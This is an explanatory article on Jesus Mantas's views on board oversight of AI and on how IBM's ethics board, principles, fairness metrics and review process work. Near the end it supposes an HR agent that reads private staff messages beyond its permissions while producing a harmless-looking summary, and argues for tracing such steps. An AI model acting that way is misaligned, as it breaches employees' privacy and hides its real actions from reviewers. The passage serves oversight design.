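# Jesus Mantas on IBM's AI Ethics Board and How Company Ethics Boards Should Work

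## Jesus Mantas and his case for company oversight of AI

An AI ethics board is a committee that a company appoints to judge whether the artificial intelligence (AI) it builds, sells and uses meets ethical standards. IBM, the American technology and consulting company, has had one since 2019, first called the AI Ethics Board and now the Responsible Technology Board. Its members are IBM's own executives and specialists. Jesus Mantas, who ran a large part of IBM's consulting business until he retired in 2025, was a member of the board but did not chair it. In 2019 he wrote an article telling company directors what to ask of managers who deploy AI. The article contains most of what he has argued publicly about overseeing AI.

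### Career

Mantas studied telecommunications and business administration at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, served as an officer in the Spanish air force and led supply chain systems for Procter & Gamble in Spain, according to *Jesus Mantas*, a profile by the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD). He later became a partner in PricewaterhouseCoopers' consulting arm. From 2002 to 2016, he ran a series of IBM businesses, including its business process outsourcing and its Latin American consulting, according to Biogen's *Board of Directors* page. He then ran strategy and acquisitions for IBM Consulting, where he bought more than 14 companies. That job also covered the IBM Institute for Business Value, the research unit whose surveys he has often quoted.

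His last post, which Fintool's *Jesus Mantas* dates to 2022–2025, was global managing partner for Business Transformation Services. Biogen describes the unit as a $9 billion business; IFF's *Jesus B. Mantas* gives $10 billion. Mantas came to AI ethics from the side of IBM that installs technology in other companies, not from a research or ethics job, so his writing focuses on risk, reputation and return on investment.

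He has been a director of the biotechnology company Biogen since 2019 and chairs its compensation committee. IFF, a maker of flavours and fragrances, appointed him to its board in July 2025, and NACD (2025) announced in October that he was joining its board. He also belonged to the first Global AI Council of the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings. Biogen's page still lists him as a member of the council, but the IFF and NACD profiles describe him as a former member.

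Apart from the 2019 article, Mantas has made few public contributions. He published an article on empathic AI with the World Economic Forum, discussed IBM's five pillars of trustworthy AI with the investor Anik Bose in BGV's webinar *The 5 Pillars of Ethical AI*, and gave a podcast interview.

### IBM's ethics work from 2015

Francesca Rossi, a research scientist, joined IBM in 2015 as its global leader for AI ethics and gathered 40 colleagues to start work on the subject, according to Baram's *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics* (2021) in Fortune magazine. The group wrote a paper, *Learning to trust AI systems*, in which IBM committed itself to setting up an internal ethics board, according to the World Economic Forum's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (2021).

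IBM (2024) lists its Principles for Trust and Transparency, three general commitments on AI and data, under 2018 in its chronology. The AI Ethics Board followed in 2019. In 2021 IBM issued an internal playbook for Ethics by Design, its method for building ethical checks into each stage of making a system.

IBM now uses the name Responsible Technology Board even for the board's early years, and gives no date for the change. *KI-Agenten*, an IBM paper on AI agents (Hagemann and Oosterbosch, 2025), still used the old name in March 2025, which suggests that the change came later. IBM now says the board's mission covers AI and "emerging technologies like quantum computing". This is a smaller expansion than the new name suggests, because the 2024 mission statement already mentioned other technologies in brackets after AI.

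Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, co-chaired the board with Rossi until she left for General Motors. Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* reported the move in May 2025. Betsy Greytok now co-chairs the board with Rossi.

### Two kinds of board

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee it on their behalf. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Most of its members usually work elsewhere. For example, IBM's *Meet the board* lists the company's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, alongside the head of Mastercard and former heads of Dow, Vanguard and Shell.

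An ethics board like IBM's is part of management. IBM describes its board as a central, multidisciplinary body that reviews and decides on ethics policies, research, products and services. It reports to the Policy Advisory Committee, a group of IBM's most senior leaders. Its members therefore judge their colleagues' projects, and everyone involved works for the same chief executive. They know the products far better than an outside director could, but are much less independent.

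An ethics board and a board of directors also do different work. An ethics board can review a single use case, meaning one application of AI with its data, its users and the people it affects. Directors meet a few times a year and mostly have to judge whether managers have a sound way of deciding on use cases. Mantas has sat on both kinds of board, on IBM's ethics board as an employee and on Biogen's board as an independent director. He wrote his 2019 article for directors.

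### The argument of 2019

The article, *Intelligent Approaches to AI* (2019), appeared in NACD Directorship, the magazine of the directors' association. Mantas began by reporting that eight in ten directors thought the ethical questions AI raises were a matter for the board of directors, but only 45% felt fully prepared to oversee them.

Boards of directors have been slow to add AI to their agendas, according to research at the Spanish business school IESE, reported in The Corner's *AI being integrated slowly into board agendas, according to IESE study* (2026). Shareholders, meanwhile, have grown more demanding. Late in 2025 the accounting firm EY interviewed stewardship leaders, who handle large investors' dealings with the companies they invest in. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reported that these leaders wanted boards to explain clearly how their companies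 govern AI.

Mantas starts from the difference between AI and ordinary software. Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. An AI system learns, and its algorithms may keep adapting on their own, so people cannot always tell why it reached a particular conclusion. This is a minor problem when a photo app puts the wrong name on a face, but a serious one when an insurer uses AI to reject claims or a bank uses it to refuse credit.

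Mantas wrote that before a company relies on AI for critical work, it needs confidence in the data, in how the AI was trained and in the rationale for every conclusion. It must be able to check that those conclusions still fit the algorithm's original purpose. Each step has to be consistent with the company's own purpose and ethical standards, and people who represent those standards have to stay involved in the critical tasks.

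Mantas put more weight on continuous learning than he needed to, because the difficulty of explaining AI systems' conclusions is enough to support his argument. Many systems stop learning when their makers release them and change only when someone retrains them. Their conclusions are just as hard to explain, because they depend on a vast number of numerical settings that nobody wrote by hand.

Mantas then turned from the difficulty of tracing reasons to the difficulty of tracing blame. The developer is responsible when a bug makes ordinary software fail, but when an AI application goes wrong, the fault may lie in the data, the training process or the people who trained the system, and several companies may have contributed. He offered no rule for dividing the liability, but he later told directors to ask whether management has a plan for it.

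Mantas then wrote that AI algorithms search for mathematically optimal answers, while in much of life people insist on ethical ones. He gave the example of a self-driving car about to crash, and asked if anyone would buy a car whose software calculates whether the pedestrians, the driver or the passengers should die. He concluded that when AI is used in decisions that affect people, ethics has to be part of those decisions.

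The contrast between optimal and ethical is less sharp than it sounds, because an answer is optimal only for some goal, and a person chose that goal. A lender can tell a system to minimise defaults, or to minimise defaults while treating age groups equally, and the optimal answer will be different. This arguably gives directors a stronger reason to step in than the one Mantas gave, since the choice of goal is a business decision and they can ask who made it and why.

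Finally, Mantas expected AI regulation to develop much as data protection had, sometimes country by country. He noted that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had made boards of directors examine their companies' compliance. But technology would change faster than governments could legislate, he argued, so companies had to govern their own use of AI, with oversight from their boards. This was a fair description of 2019, two years before the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act. It fits the present less well, now that companies face that act and local rules such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

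Mantas argued that reputation gives companies a reason to fill the gap left by slow legislation, even when restraint costs money. He asked readers to imagine what would happen to a lender's brand if the public learned that it had routinely refused applicants because of bias in its AI, and he cited research that put the rise in reputation-linked losses between 2011 and 2016 at 461%. Rossi, speaking for IBM, similarly told Baram that a company should not do something that would damage clients' trust, even if regulation allows it.

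Reputation gives companies a real motive to prevent harm when the harm becomes public and customers can go elsewhere, but a weak one when nobody can trace the harm. Mantas himself started from the premise that the reasons for an AI system's decision are hard to trace. An applicant rejected by a biased system may never learn of the bias. For his argument to cover such cases, there must be either regulators or an internal body that looks for problems before customers complain.

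### Six themes for directors

Mantas turned the argument into six themes for discussion among directors, and gave lists of questions for five of them.

On business strategy, Mantas imagined a delivery company whose AI routes parcels around storms, and asked what would happen to its competitors. He said directors should find out whether management has a map that quantifies the opportunities and threats of AI. He added that they can learn a lot about how seriously the company takes AI from whether such a map exists.

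His second theme, culture, is largely about employees' fear of AI. Those who expect it to take their jobs will not trust it, and then the investment fails. He wanted staff to look at the system's recommendation before applying their own experience, and wrote that people and AI together perform better than either alone, citing "many studies" without naming one. The hardest question is what the company plans to do for the workers whose roles AI is most likely to change. He quoted an IBM survey of some 5,000 executives, 67% of whom expected automation and AI to require roles that did not yet exist.

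On reporting and controls, Mantas noted that auditors check samples because they cannot inspect every transaction, but AI can. He then asked how fully management knows about the company's current and planned uses of AI, especially in its core products. Most of the other questions depend on the answer, because nobody can assess a system they don't know the company runs.

The section on new risks covers biased training data, such as in a loan system, and adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a tiny change to the input and the algorithm's decision changes sharply. The change might be to an image, and a person would hardly notice it. A director without technical training can ask whether the company has documented the possible attacks on each of its use cases and has plans to limit the damage. A manager who has not done this work will find it hard to bluff.

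Mantas asked four questions under the theme of ethics and trust, the last of which was about an ethics board. The first three were whether the company is turning its existing conduct guidelines and values into guidelines for AI, whether it will teach them to the people who work with AI, and whether it plans to build ethics governance into its AI projects. The fourth applies if the company uses enough AI to warrant a board: "should an AI ethics advisory board be established?"

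Governance, the sixth theme, has no list of questions. Mantas suggested that directors add AI to their yearly evaluation of the company's ethics and conduct guidelines, and that the governance committee oversee any internal AI policies management writes.

He doubted that audit and risk committees could take on all this, because they often have full agendas and their members may lack the technical experience. His model was BBVA, a global bank based in Spain, whose board has a separate committee for technology and cybersecurity. The committee, made up mostly of independent directors, questions the bank's chief officers for information technology, information security and data, reviews the long-term strategy and recent attacks, and helps the audit and risk committees understand the technical issues.

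Mantas learned about the committee from Sunir Kapoor, a BBVA director who had helped to create it, so the account is favourable and comes from an insider. The committee examined AI in depth only "at times", so the example supports having a separate committee for technology but offers much less evidence about the oversight of AI in particular.

### How far he recommended an ethics board

In the article, Mantas raised the idea of an ethics board as a question rather than arguing for it. He made the answer depend on how much AI the company uses, but gave no threshold. He did not mention IBM's board, although it received its mandate that year. According to a note at the end, the views are "strictly his own", but IBM hosts a reprint on its website.

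He also wrote of an *advisory* board, while IBM credits its own with "governance and decision-making". *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out design choices for AI companies, which include the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership and resources, and whether its decisions should bind the company. Mantas's question addresses only the last of these, through the word "advisory", so a director who answered yes would still have nearly all of them to make.

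### The 2022 survey and the 2024 statement

In 2021 IBM's Institute for Business Value and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,200 executives in 22 countries. IBM published the results in April 2022, and AIwire's *Responsibility for AI Ethics Shifts from Tech Silo to Broader Executive Champions* (2022) carried the announcement. Asked who was primarily accountable for AI ethics in their organisation, 80% named a non-technical executive, up from 15% in 2018. The most common answer was the chief executive, at 28%. Only 10% named members of the board of directors, the group Mantas had addressed in 2019, though 58% said the board's directives strongly influenced their ethics strategy.

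Fewer than a quarter of the organisations surveyed had put AI ethics into operation, and fewer than a fifth of respondents strongly agreed that their organisation's conduct matched its stated principles. Mantas, commenting for IBM, said there had been "little progress across the industry" in building ethics into practice. He called trustworthy AI a business imperative and a social expectation as well as a matter of compliance, and said companies could adopt a governance model and apply ethical principles from a system's design to its use.

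These figures are dated, because the executives answered in 2021, before generative AI reached the general public. The executives were also describing their own companies, and IBM sells services to firms that want to close the gap it reported. The unflattering answers are more credible than the rest, because executives had little reason to invent them.

Two years later IBM marked the ethics board's fifth anniversary with short statements from four people, including Mantas, whom it identified as a board member. He predicted that people would one day teach case studies about IBM's ethical use of AI, and credited the board with giving "a compass and beacon to translate ethical concepts into implementable actions". He was proudest of Ethics by Design, which in his view concerned people as much as technology. He traced the board's guidance to work with the World Economic Forum in 2018, a year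 before the date IBM gives for the board's mandate.

Mantas was paying tribute in a company publication, and he named no project that the board had stopped or altered. Jon Lester, an IBM vice president for human resources technology, came closer to describing the board's work. He had brought it several proposals, and said its advice helped his team ensure that humans would keep making the decisions about people.

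## IBM's principles and the five pillars of trustworthy AI

Mantas praised IBM's ethics board for turning ethical concepts into actions. IBM had set out those concepts in its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency, which are commitments by the company, and in the five pillars, which are properties it expects an AI system to have.

### The principles of 2018

IBM's first principle is that AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it. IBM also promises to invest in workers' skills. The principle is hard to break, because a bank that cuts its loan officers from ten to two can still say that AI augments the two who remain.

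The second principle, that data and insights belong to their creator, is the most concrete. IBM uses "creator" to mean its client, who keeps the rights to its data and to whatever IBM's AI learns from it. IBM promises to use the data only if the client agrees and only for the purposes in the contract. It also says it builds no back doors into its products for any government agency.

For a bank that uses IBM's software, this settles whether the bank or IBM owns the loan records. It doesn't give ownership to the applicants described in them. Some IBM staff have read the principle more generously. In Women in AI Ethics' *Responsible AI at Scale with Beth Rudden*, Rudden, then a data scientist at IBM, linked it to the consent of the people whose data a company uses. Churchill wrote in *Foundations of trustworthy AI* that data belongs to its "human creators". IBM's detailed commitments on ownership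 include neither idea, although IBM separately promises to obey privacy law.

The third principle is that new technology, including AI, must be transparent and explainable. IBM promises to disclose when and why it uses AI in its products, where the main data came from and how it trained the systems. It concedes that "bias can never be fully eliminated" and promises to keep testing for it. IBM later restated the principle to include mitigating harmful bias.

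In the IBM slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Hodac (2018) shortened the three principles to purpose, ownership and explainability. The pillars are meant to give engineers something to measure, which the principles do not.

IBM's original four pillars were explainability, fairness, adversarial robustness and transparency. Alessandro Curioni, who ran IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, presented them at a conference in April 2019. His slides, *Trusted AI for Business*, pair each pillar with a piece of software or a document. IBM added privacy later. Mantas never lists the pillars in his 2019 NACD Directorship article, but three of the risks he describes there (biased data, decisions nobody can explain and adversarial attacks) match fairness, explainability and adversarial robustness.

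### Explainability and transparency

Explainability means being able to say why a system reached a particular conclusion, such as refusing a loan applicant. Transparency means disclosing facts about the system as a whole, such as who trained it, on what data, for what purpose and with what known weaknesses. A lender can publish all of that and still be unable to tell an applicant why the system refused them, or it can give every applicant a reason while keeping its training data secret.

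IBM's wording blurs the distinction between explainability and transparency. IBM opens its definition of explainability by asking for transparency about what went into an algorithm's recommendations, then asks for much the same thing under transparency. Churchill distinguishes them more clearly, saying that transparency gives a view into the technology, while explanations let people understand how AI reached a conclusion about, say, their creditworthiness.

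Under the explainability pillar, any system whose decisions could seriously affect individuals should be able to show how and why it reached a conclusion, in terms that people without technical training can follow. The system's owners should also publish information such as its confidence levels and the errors it makes.

The associated tool is AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit. It had eight methods at its release, according to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), and two years later it had ten. It needs several because, as Arya, Bellamy and colleagues point out in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), people want different things from an explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons and a way to reverse the decision. A regulator wants to know how the system behaves overall, and a developer wants to find where its output is uncertain.

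A financial institution that worked with the IBM team narrowed what it needed explained to four things: which factors matter most to the model in general, which factors drove a particular decision, the smallest change that would alter that decision, and whether similar cases get the same answer. Each calls for a different method, so a company that asks only for "an explanation" hasn't specified what it wants.

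Sometimes the best method is a simpler model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a contest to predict who would repay a home equity loan and explain the predictions. IBM won with a model made of two rules, each with three conditions. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the most accurate models.

Other methods explain an opaque model's decisions after it has made them. In one company's IT department, a model sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories. Experts there judged about 80% of the toolkit's explanations of the model's mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% under the previous approach. This shows that the explanations made sense to people who knew the work, but not that they matched what the model had computed. Even a correct explanation doesn't establish whether the reason is a good one. If the bank can show that its system refused a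 68-year-old because of their age, it still has to justify that decision.

IBM's tool for transparency is the AI FactSheet, a document in which the supplier of an AI service tells customers about the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from the declarations in which manufacturers describe a product's origins and the tests they have run on it. A FactSheet helps customers compare services, but the supplier chooses which tests to run and reports its own results. Someone outside the company would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the FactSheet is accurate.

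### Robustness and privacy

A robust system handles abnormal inputs and deliberate attacks without causing unintended harm. In IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, IBM researcher Kush Varshney applies all the pillars to a mortgage model. He says a robust model would also cope with changes in the world, such as the start of a pandemic.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers only deliberate attacks. Curioni described it as a toolkit for "attacking" and defending AI. Developers use it to try known attacks on their own model and then to test defences. A good result doesn't rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet. It also has little bearing on how the model would perform in a pandemic, when honest borrowers with ordinary-looking records suddenly stop repaying. Varshney calls designing tests for unexpected conditions a mixture of art and science.

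Privacy, the latest of the five pillars, requires a company to collect as little personal data as it can, state what the data is for and prevent other uses. People should be able to control how the company collects and uses their data. AI creates a new way for data to leak. Varshney notes that even if a bank stores its applicants' incomes securely, a model trained on them may reveal them to someone who asks the right series of questions.

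IBM links the privacy pillar to its privacy portal rather than to a testing toolkit. Ganapini (2021), a philosopher who disclosed that she was working with Rossi's team, likewise matches the other four pillars with tools in her summary, *Responsible Use of Technology*, but quotes only a pledge for privacy. A toolkit could measure leaks, but it could not determine how much data is "necessary", because that depends on what the company is trying to do. For example, a lender that wants to treat people fairly may need to compare its approval rates for older and younger applicants, which it cannot do unless it records their ages.

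### Fairness in numbers

IBM defines fairness as the equitable treatment of individuals or groups by an AI system. IBM released its toolkit, AI Fairness 360, with 71 measures of bias and nine methods of reducing it. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) say in *AI Fairness 360* that they included so many because no single measure is best in every context. They also cite a proof that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

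Mantas gave the example of a system that learns from past loan records in which some age groups have few approvals. The system finds the correlation between age and approval, turns it into a rule and gives those groups lower scores. He added that perfectly balanced data would not prevent this if the few people training the system had biases.

Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply for loans, and 400 of the older and 700 of the younger applicants would repay. A model approves exactly those 1,100 people. The model is fair by one of the toolkit's measures and unfair by another.

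**Disparate impact** is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by the approval rate of the advantaged group. A value of 1 means equal rates. A common rule of thumb, which comes from US guidelines on hiring, treats anything below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Here the older applicants are the disadvantaged group:

0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57

**Equal opportunity difference** considers only the people who deserve approval, in this case those who would repay. It is the share of them who get a loan in the disadvantaged group, minus the same share in the advantaged group. A value of 0 means equal treatment:

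400/400 − 700/700 = 0

The model is perfectly fair by one measure and well below the threshold by the other. The lender could raise the disparate impact ratio to 0.8 by lending to more older people or to fewer younger ones:

| Older approved | Younger approved | Disparate impact | Equal opportunity difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 700 | 0.57 | 0 | Everyone who borrows repays |
| 560 | 700 | 0.80 | 0 | 160 older borrowers default |
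| 400 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 200 younger people who would repay get no loan |

The middle row passes both tests, but it harms the lender and probably the 160 people who now have a debt they can't repay. It also fails a third test, the average odds difference, which takes into account how often each group is wrongly approved. That happens to 160 of the 600 older applicants who would default and to none of the younger ones, so the measure rises from 0 to 0.13.

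All this assumes the lender knows who would repay, but Mantas's records contain past approvals instead. Suppose 700 people in each group would have repaid, but loan officers approved only 400 of the older ones. A model that copies the officers has an equal opportunity difference of 0 when the lender checks it against those records. When the lender checks it against who would have repaid, the difference is 400/700 − 700/700, or −0.43, because the model turns away 300 older people who would have repaid.

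Disparate impact is 0.57 whether the cause is a real difference in repayment or the officers' prejudice. It is the more useful measure for detecting a problem in Mantas's case, but someone has to investigate how the records came about to determine the cause.

People can disagree even about which group is disadvantaged. Bellamy and colleagues treat older people as the privileged group in a well-known set of German credit records. If the lender did the same here, the ratio would be 0.70/0.40, or 1.75, and the model would appear to favour the disadvantaged group.

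### Who picks the measure

The biggest challenge, Varshney writes, is that every pillar has more than one measure, "each with differing policy consequences". A company that adopts the five pillars must therefore still decide what its systems must do. If nobody senior makes that decision, a data scientist will make it by choosing a function from a toolkit.

The fairness team saw how difficult this is when they designed a web demonstration. Early versions asked users to choose a dataset, one or two characteristics such as race or sex, and one of up to five fairness measures. This overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, so the team asked users to choose only one of three datasets at the start and showed them all five measures. The change made the demonstration easier to use, but a lender with a real model still has to decide which measure to apply.

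In the United States, disparate impact is a legal doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, amended its rules on the doctrine under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. It argued that the act does not permit tests based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*.

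The doctrine still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and remains in some state laws, so the change mainly affects products such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. But the Act does not cover age, so it would not help Mantas's older applicants. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reported that two organisations sued over the new rule in October. Unless they win, many American lenders will face less federal pressure to act on a ratio of 0.57, and more of that decision will be left to the companies.

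### The framework of 2026

IBM has since revised both the principles and the pillars. Its new Responsible Technology & Governance Framework appears in *What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024), an explainer that IBM has updated. The company seems to have renamed the ethics board before making these revisions, because one undated edition of IBM's *Responsible AI* has the board's new name alongside the old principles and all five pillars.

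| | Earlier version | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| First principle | AI augments human intelligence | Technology augments human capabilities |
| Second principle | Data and insights belong to their creator | Technology rests on responsible data governance |
| Third principle | New technology is transparent and explainable | Technology is open and transparent |
| Pillars | Explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency, privacy | Transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, privacy |
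| Impact dimensions | None | Human agency and trust, societal well-being, environmental sustainability |

Stryker's one stated reason for the framework is that it extends the same governance model to AI agents, quantum computing and future technologies. This explains why the first principle now refers to technology rather than AI, but Stryker does not explain the other changes.

The second principle has become broader and vaguer. Responsible governance can cover data that no client created, such as text from the web, and could protect the people the data describes. But the principle no longer specifies who owns a client's data. IBM's contracts may still give clients the same rights, but clients can no longer cite the principle to support them.

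IBM has dropped explainability from its third principle and its list of pillars, and now places explanations under transparency. The old concepts overlapped so much that merging them loses little in the definitions. The danger is that a company can satisfy a transparency requirement with a thorough FactSheet and never tell a rejected applicant why it turned them down. Stryker still says that AI must be explainable if it helps make important decisions.

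The fairness pillar now includes alignment with human values, so it covers harms other than unequal treatment, such as a chatbot that is equally abusive to everyone. This also makes it harder to choose a measure. Lenders can at least calculate the competing definitions of fairness, but with values, people disagree about which ones a system should follow even before they try to measure them.

The impact dimensions concern a technology's effects on people and the environment, while the pillars concern the properties of a system. Rossi had raised part of this idea before the framework existed, telling Fortune (2021) that accountability, human agency and the effect of AI on the workforce mattered alongside the five pillars. Human agency is now a dimension, and effects on the workforce would fit under societal well-being. A loan model could meet all four pillars and still leave the bank's staff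 unable to overrule it, and a reviewer can now object to this under human agency. Stryker lists no measures for the dimensions, so the reviewer would also have to decide how much control the staff should have.

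## How IBM's AI Ethics Board is organised and how it reviews a use of AI

At IBM, a focal point usually reviews a use case first. Focal points are employees trained in AI ethics who work in the same business unit as the team proposing the use case. They can settle a case themselves or send it to the AI Ethics Board, now called the Responsible Technology Board. The board oversees the policies that focal points apply, so it influences even projects that its members never discuss.

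### The board's mission and the layers around it

In 2024 IBM still described the board's mission as "governance and decision-making". IBM now says the mission is to provide "governance, standards and practical application of principles". The new wording omits decision-making, although IBM still mentions it in a shorter description of the board.

IBM originally planned a weaker board that would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development of AI, according to the commitment that Ganapini quotes. That plan was close to the advisory board Mantas suggested to directors in 2019. The board now also decides cases, but IBM has not explained how far a business unit must follow its decisions.

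According to IBM, the Policy Advisory Committee sits above the board and helps set the company's strategy and risk tolerance. This limits the ethics board's freedom, because members who think a profitable product is too risky may have to persuade the people who helped decide how much risk IBM should accept.

The focal points sit below the board. IBM needs them because in 2021 it had more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries, too many for one central board to oversee, according to the World Economic Forum. Focal points hold an official role, while the advocacy network is made up of volunteers who promote ethical practice in their own teams. Some come from employee groups formed around a shared background or interest, and they help inform the board's positions.

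An AI Ethics Project Office connects these layers. It keeps the board informed about the industry and IBM's strategy, and helps prepare its agenda. The agenda matters because the board has limited time and somebody must choose which cases it discusses.

### Members and chairs

The board had about 20 members in 2021, all department leaders, according to Euronews (2021). The members IBM named in 2024 included Varshney and executives responsible for sustainability, public policy, company culture and AI software. Mantas came from consulting, and Jon Lester was joining from human resources (HR) technology.

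Some members run the departments whose projects the board may have to judge. For example, the executive for AI software, unlike a colleague from public policy, has a commercial interest in releasing products.

Rossi has co-chaired the board since 2019. Montgomery, the other original co-chair, was a lawyer who had also served as corporate secretary to IBM's board of directors, according to IBM's *Christina Montgomery*. Rossi and her current co-chair, Greytok, compare governance to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster.

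The board also has to reject some proposals, and IBM has made at least one rejection public. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings, but the board declined. Montgomery told Reuters, in a report carried by Euronews, that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy. The board had compared the system with doing the job without AI, which is a useful test for any proposal.

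### From proposal to decision

When a team proposes a use case, the focal point looks at who will use the technology, where they will use it and what data it uses. The focal point also considers whether someone could later use it for another purpose and cause harm. IBM lists these criteria for its Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment.

The review also has to cover the law and IBM's own principles, because IBM says the board checks use cases against both. IBM makes the results of reviews available to all employees, so a focal point can look at earlier cases for guidance. This should help different units treat similar projects alike, although IBM has not said whether an earlier decision is binding.

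The focal point then either settles the case, adding safeguards if needed, or sends it to the board. IBM has said only that focal points escalate issues "where required", and has given no threshold. A sensible threshold would depend on the possible harm as well as the focal point's confidence, because even someone who is quite sure that a tool for firing people is acceptable may be the wrong person to approve it alone.

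The board can impose safeguards too. Microsoft offers a clearer public example than IBM. Euronews reported that Microsoft's review panel approved Custom Neural Voice, a product that creates synthetic voices, but required checks that people had consented to having their voices copied. Staff trained in company policy also had to approve purchases. These conditions are more specific than a general instruction to use the product responsibly, because they set out what must happen before a sale and who must check it.

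### An illustration: a tool for promotions

Suppose IBM's HR department proposes a tool that reads employees' records and recommends people for promotion. This proposal would raise most of the questions a focal point has to ask.

| Question | Concern about the promotion tool | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What data does it use? | Past promotions may reflect managers' prejudices | Test the records and recommendations for bias |
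| Who will use it, and where? | Managers in different countries may misunderstand its limits | Train managers before giving them access |
| What harm or secondary use is possible? | HR could reuse the scores to choose whom to dismiss | Restrict access and require a new review for other uses |
| Does it comply with the law? | Employment rules differ from place to place | Have lawyers approve it for each location |
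| Has IBM decided a similar case? | A hiring tool may have had the same problems | Start with the safeguards that worked there |
| Does it meet the pillars? | A manager may be unable to explain a recommendation | Show the reasons for every recommendation |

The focal point can also check the promotion tool against Lester's principle that "humans will continue to make decisions about humans." The tool would pass if it gathered evidence for a manager to consider, but not if it promoted people automatically.

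A ranked list is harder to judge, because the manager makes the final choice but may simply approve the first name. Suppose managers choose the top candidate on the list in 98 cases out of 100. They may be deferring to the tool, or the tool may be good at finding the people they would have chosen anyway.

To find out, HR could randomly assign some managers to decide without seeing the list. If those managers chose the tool's top candidate in 70 cases out of 100, the list would be changing roughly 28 of every 100 decisions. The board would then need to know whether the changed decisions were better. If they were not, it could require managers to record their own choice and reasons before seeing the list. Mantas recommended the opposite order, in which staff see the system's answer first.

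Because the tool could affect careers in every unit, the focal point should probably send it to the board. The board might approve a version that summarises each candidate's record but reject the ranking. Its decision would help the next focal point who receives a similar proposal, such as one for choosing people for a leadership course.

### How the review gets its information

Focal points get much of the evidence they need to assess a system from Ethics by Design, a method that the board sponsors and IBM imposes through a corporate directive. Its playbook lists the tests and tools developers should use at each stage of their work. According to IBM (2023), the people responsible for systems must follow the method and complete an "Evidence Questionnaire".

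IBM also divides responsibility. The model owner answers for a system's compliance and operation. Lawyers assess legal and ethical concerns, and data scientists have to know what data went into the model and what its results mean. A particular person in HR would therefore have to answer for the promotion tool, even if an engineer in another department built it.

IBM tracks HR systems more closely. It combined its own directives, legal requirements and outside standards for these systems in one workflow, partly in response to New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Someone proposing the promotion tool would therefore have to answer questions about privacy, ethics and the law in the same process.

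The Integrated Governance Program connects this work across the company. IBM built the program on its experience with the General Data Protection Regulation. Its central tool is the Privacy and AI Management System (PIMS), a shared platform that assesses the risks of AI and registers it when IBM puts it into production. By March 2024, PIMS tracked more than 5,500 applications and business processes, according to IBM's *Building trust in AI*, though not all of them involved AI.

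The programme also contains an AI Baseline, which collects principles that recur in regulations and voluntary commitments. The ethics board contributes to it. Lee Cox, an IBM vice president in charge of integrated governance, says that system owners now receive a list of tasks instead of having to work out which laws apply to them.

This makes busy people more likely to comply, which is why IBM engineer Neera Mathur told Brown, in *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program*, that reducing "compliance fatigue" was her highest priority. But a task list works best for problems that somebody has already turned into a rule. It might require HR to test the promotion tool for bias without prompting anyone to ask whether managers should be ranking their staff this way at all, so the focal point still has to raise that question.

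IBM's published results for the programme mostly concern speed. In early 2024, IBM began testing new standards for recording where data came from. The time needed to clear third-party data then fell by an estimated 58% over eight months, and the time for IBM's own data fell by 62%, according to IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*. Faster clearance helps developers, but these figures don't show whether reviewers caught more harmful uses.

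The AI Risk Atlas helps reviewers look for problems they might otherwise miss. IBM developed it in 2024 from the board's paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI. The atlas describes more than 60 risks, with their possible effects and examples, and anyone can use it for free. According to IBM, a questionnaire in watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI, identifies the risks that apply to a use case and produces a risk profile.

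If the promotion tool used a language model to summarise employees' records, for instance, a reviewer would need to consider whether the model might invent or omit an achievement. A reviewer can learn of that possibility from a catalogue, but the team must still test how often it happens, and someone must decide how many errors are acceptable when they could prevent someone from being promoted.

### Generative AI and agents

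The atlas extended the review to generative AI. IBM next had to address AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out using other software. A promotion tool that only writes summaries has a fairly limited use, but an agent given the same job might search staff messages, email managers for opinions and update personnel files. The focal point then has to consider what the agent could do as well as what it might write.

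IBM's *AI agents* (2025), published that March and credited to the ethics board, covers these risks and their governance. In *Agentic AI* (2025), IBM's privacy and technology office recommends that a company keep a single catalogue of the agents it is developing or using, trace each step they take and monitor them for problems such as irrelevant answers and changes in performance.

Tracing matters because a harmless final answer can hide a harmful step. The HR agent might produce a fair summary after reading private messages it had no reason to open. A reviewer who saw only the summary would approve it. The trace would show the privacy violation if someone looked at it and the agent's permissions made clear what it was allowed to read.

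IBM has also revised its robustness pillar to include the unpredictable behaviour of other AI systems. A reviewer therefore has to test, for example, how the HR agent behaves when a scheduling agent sends it wrong information.

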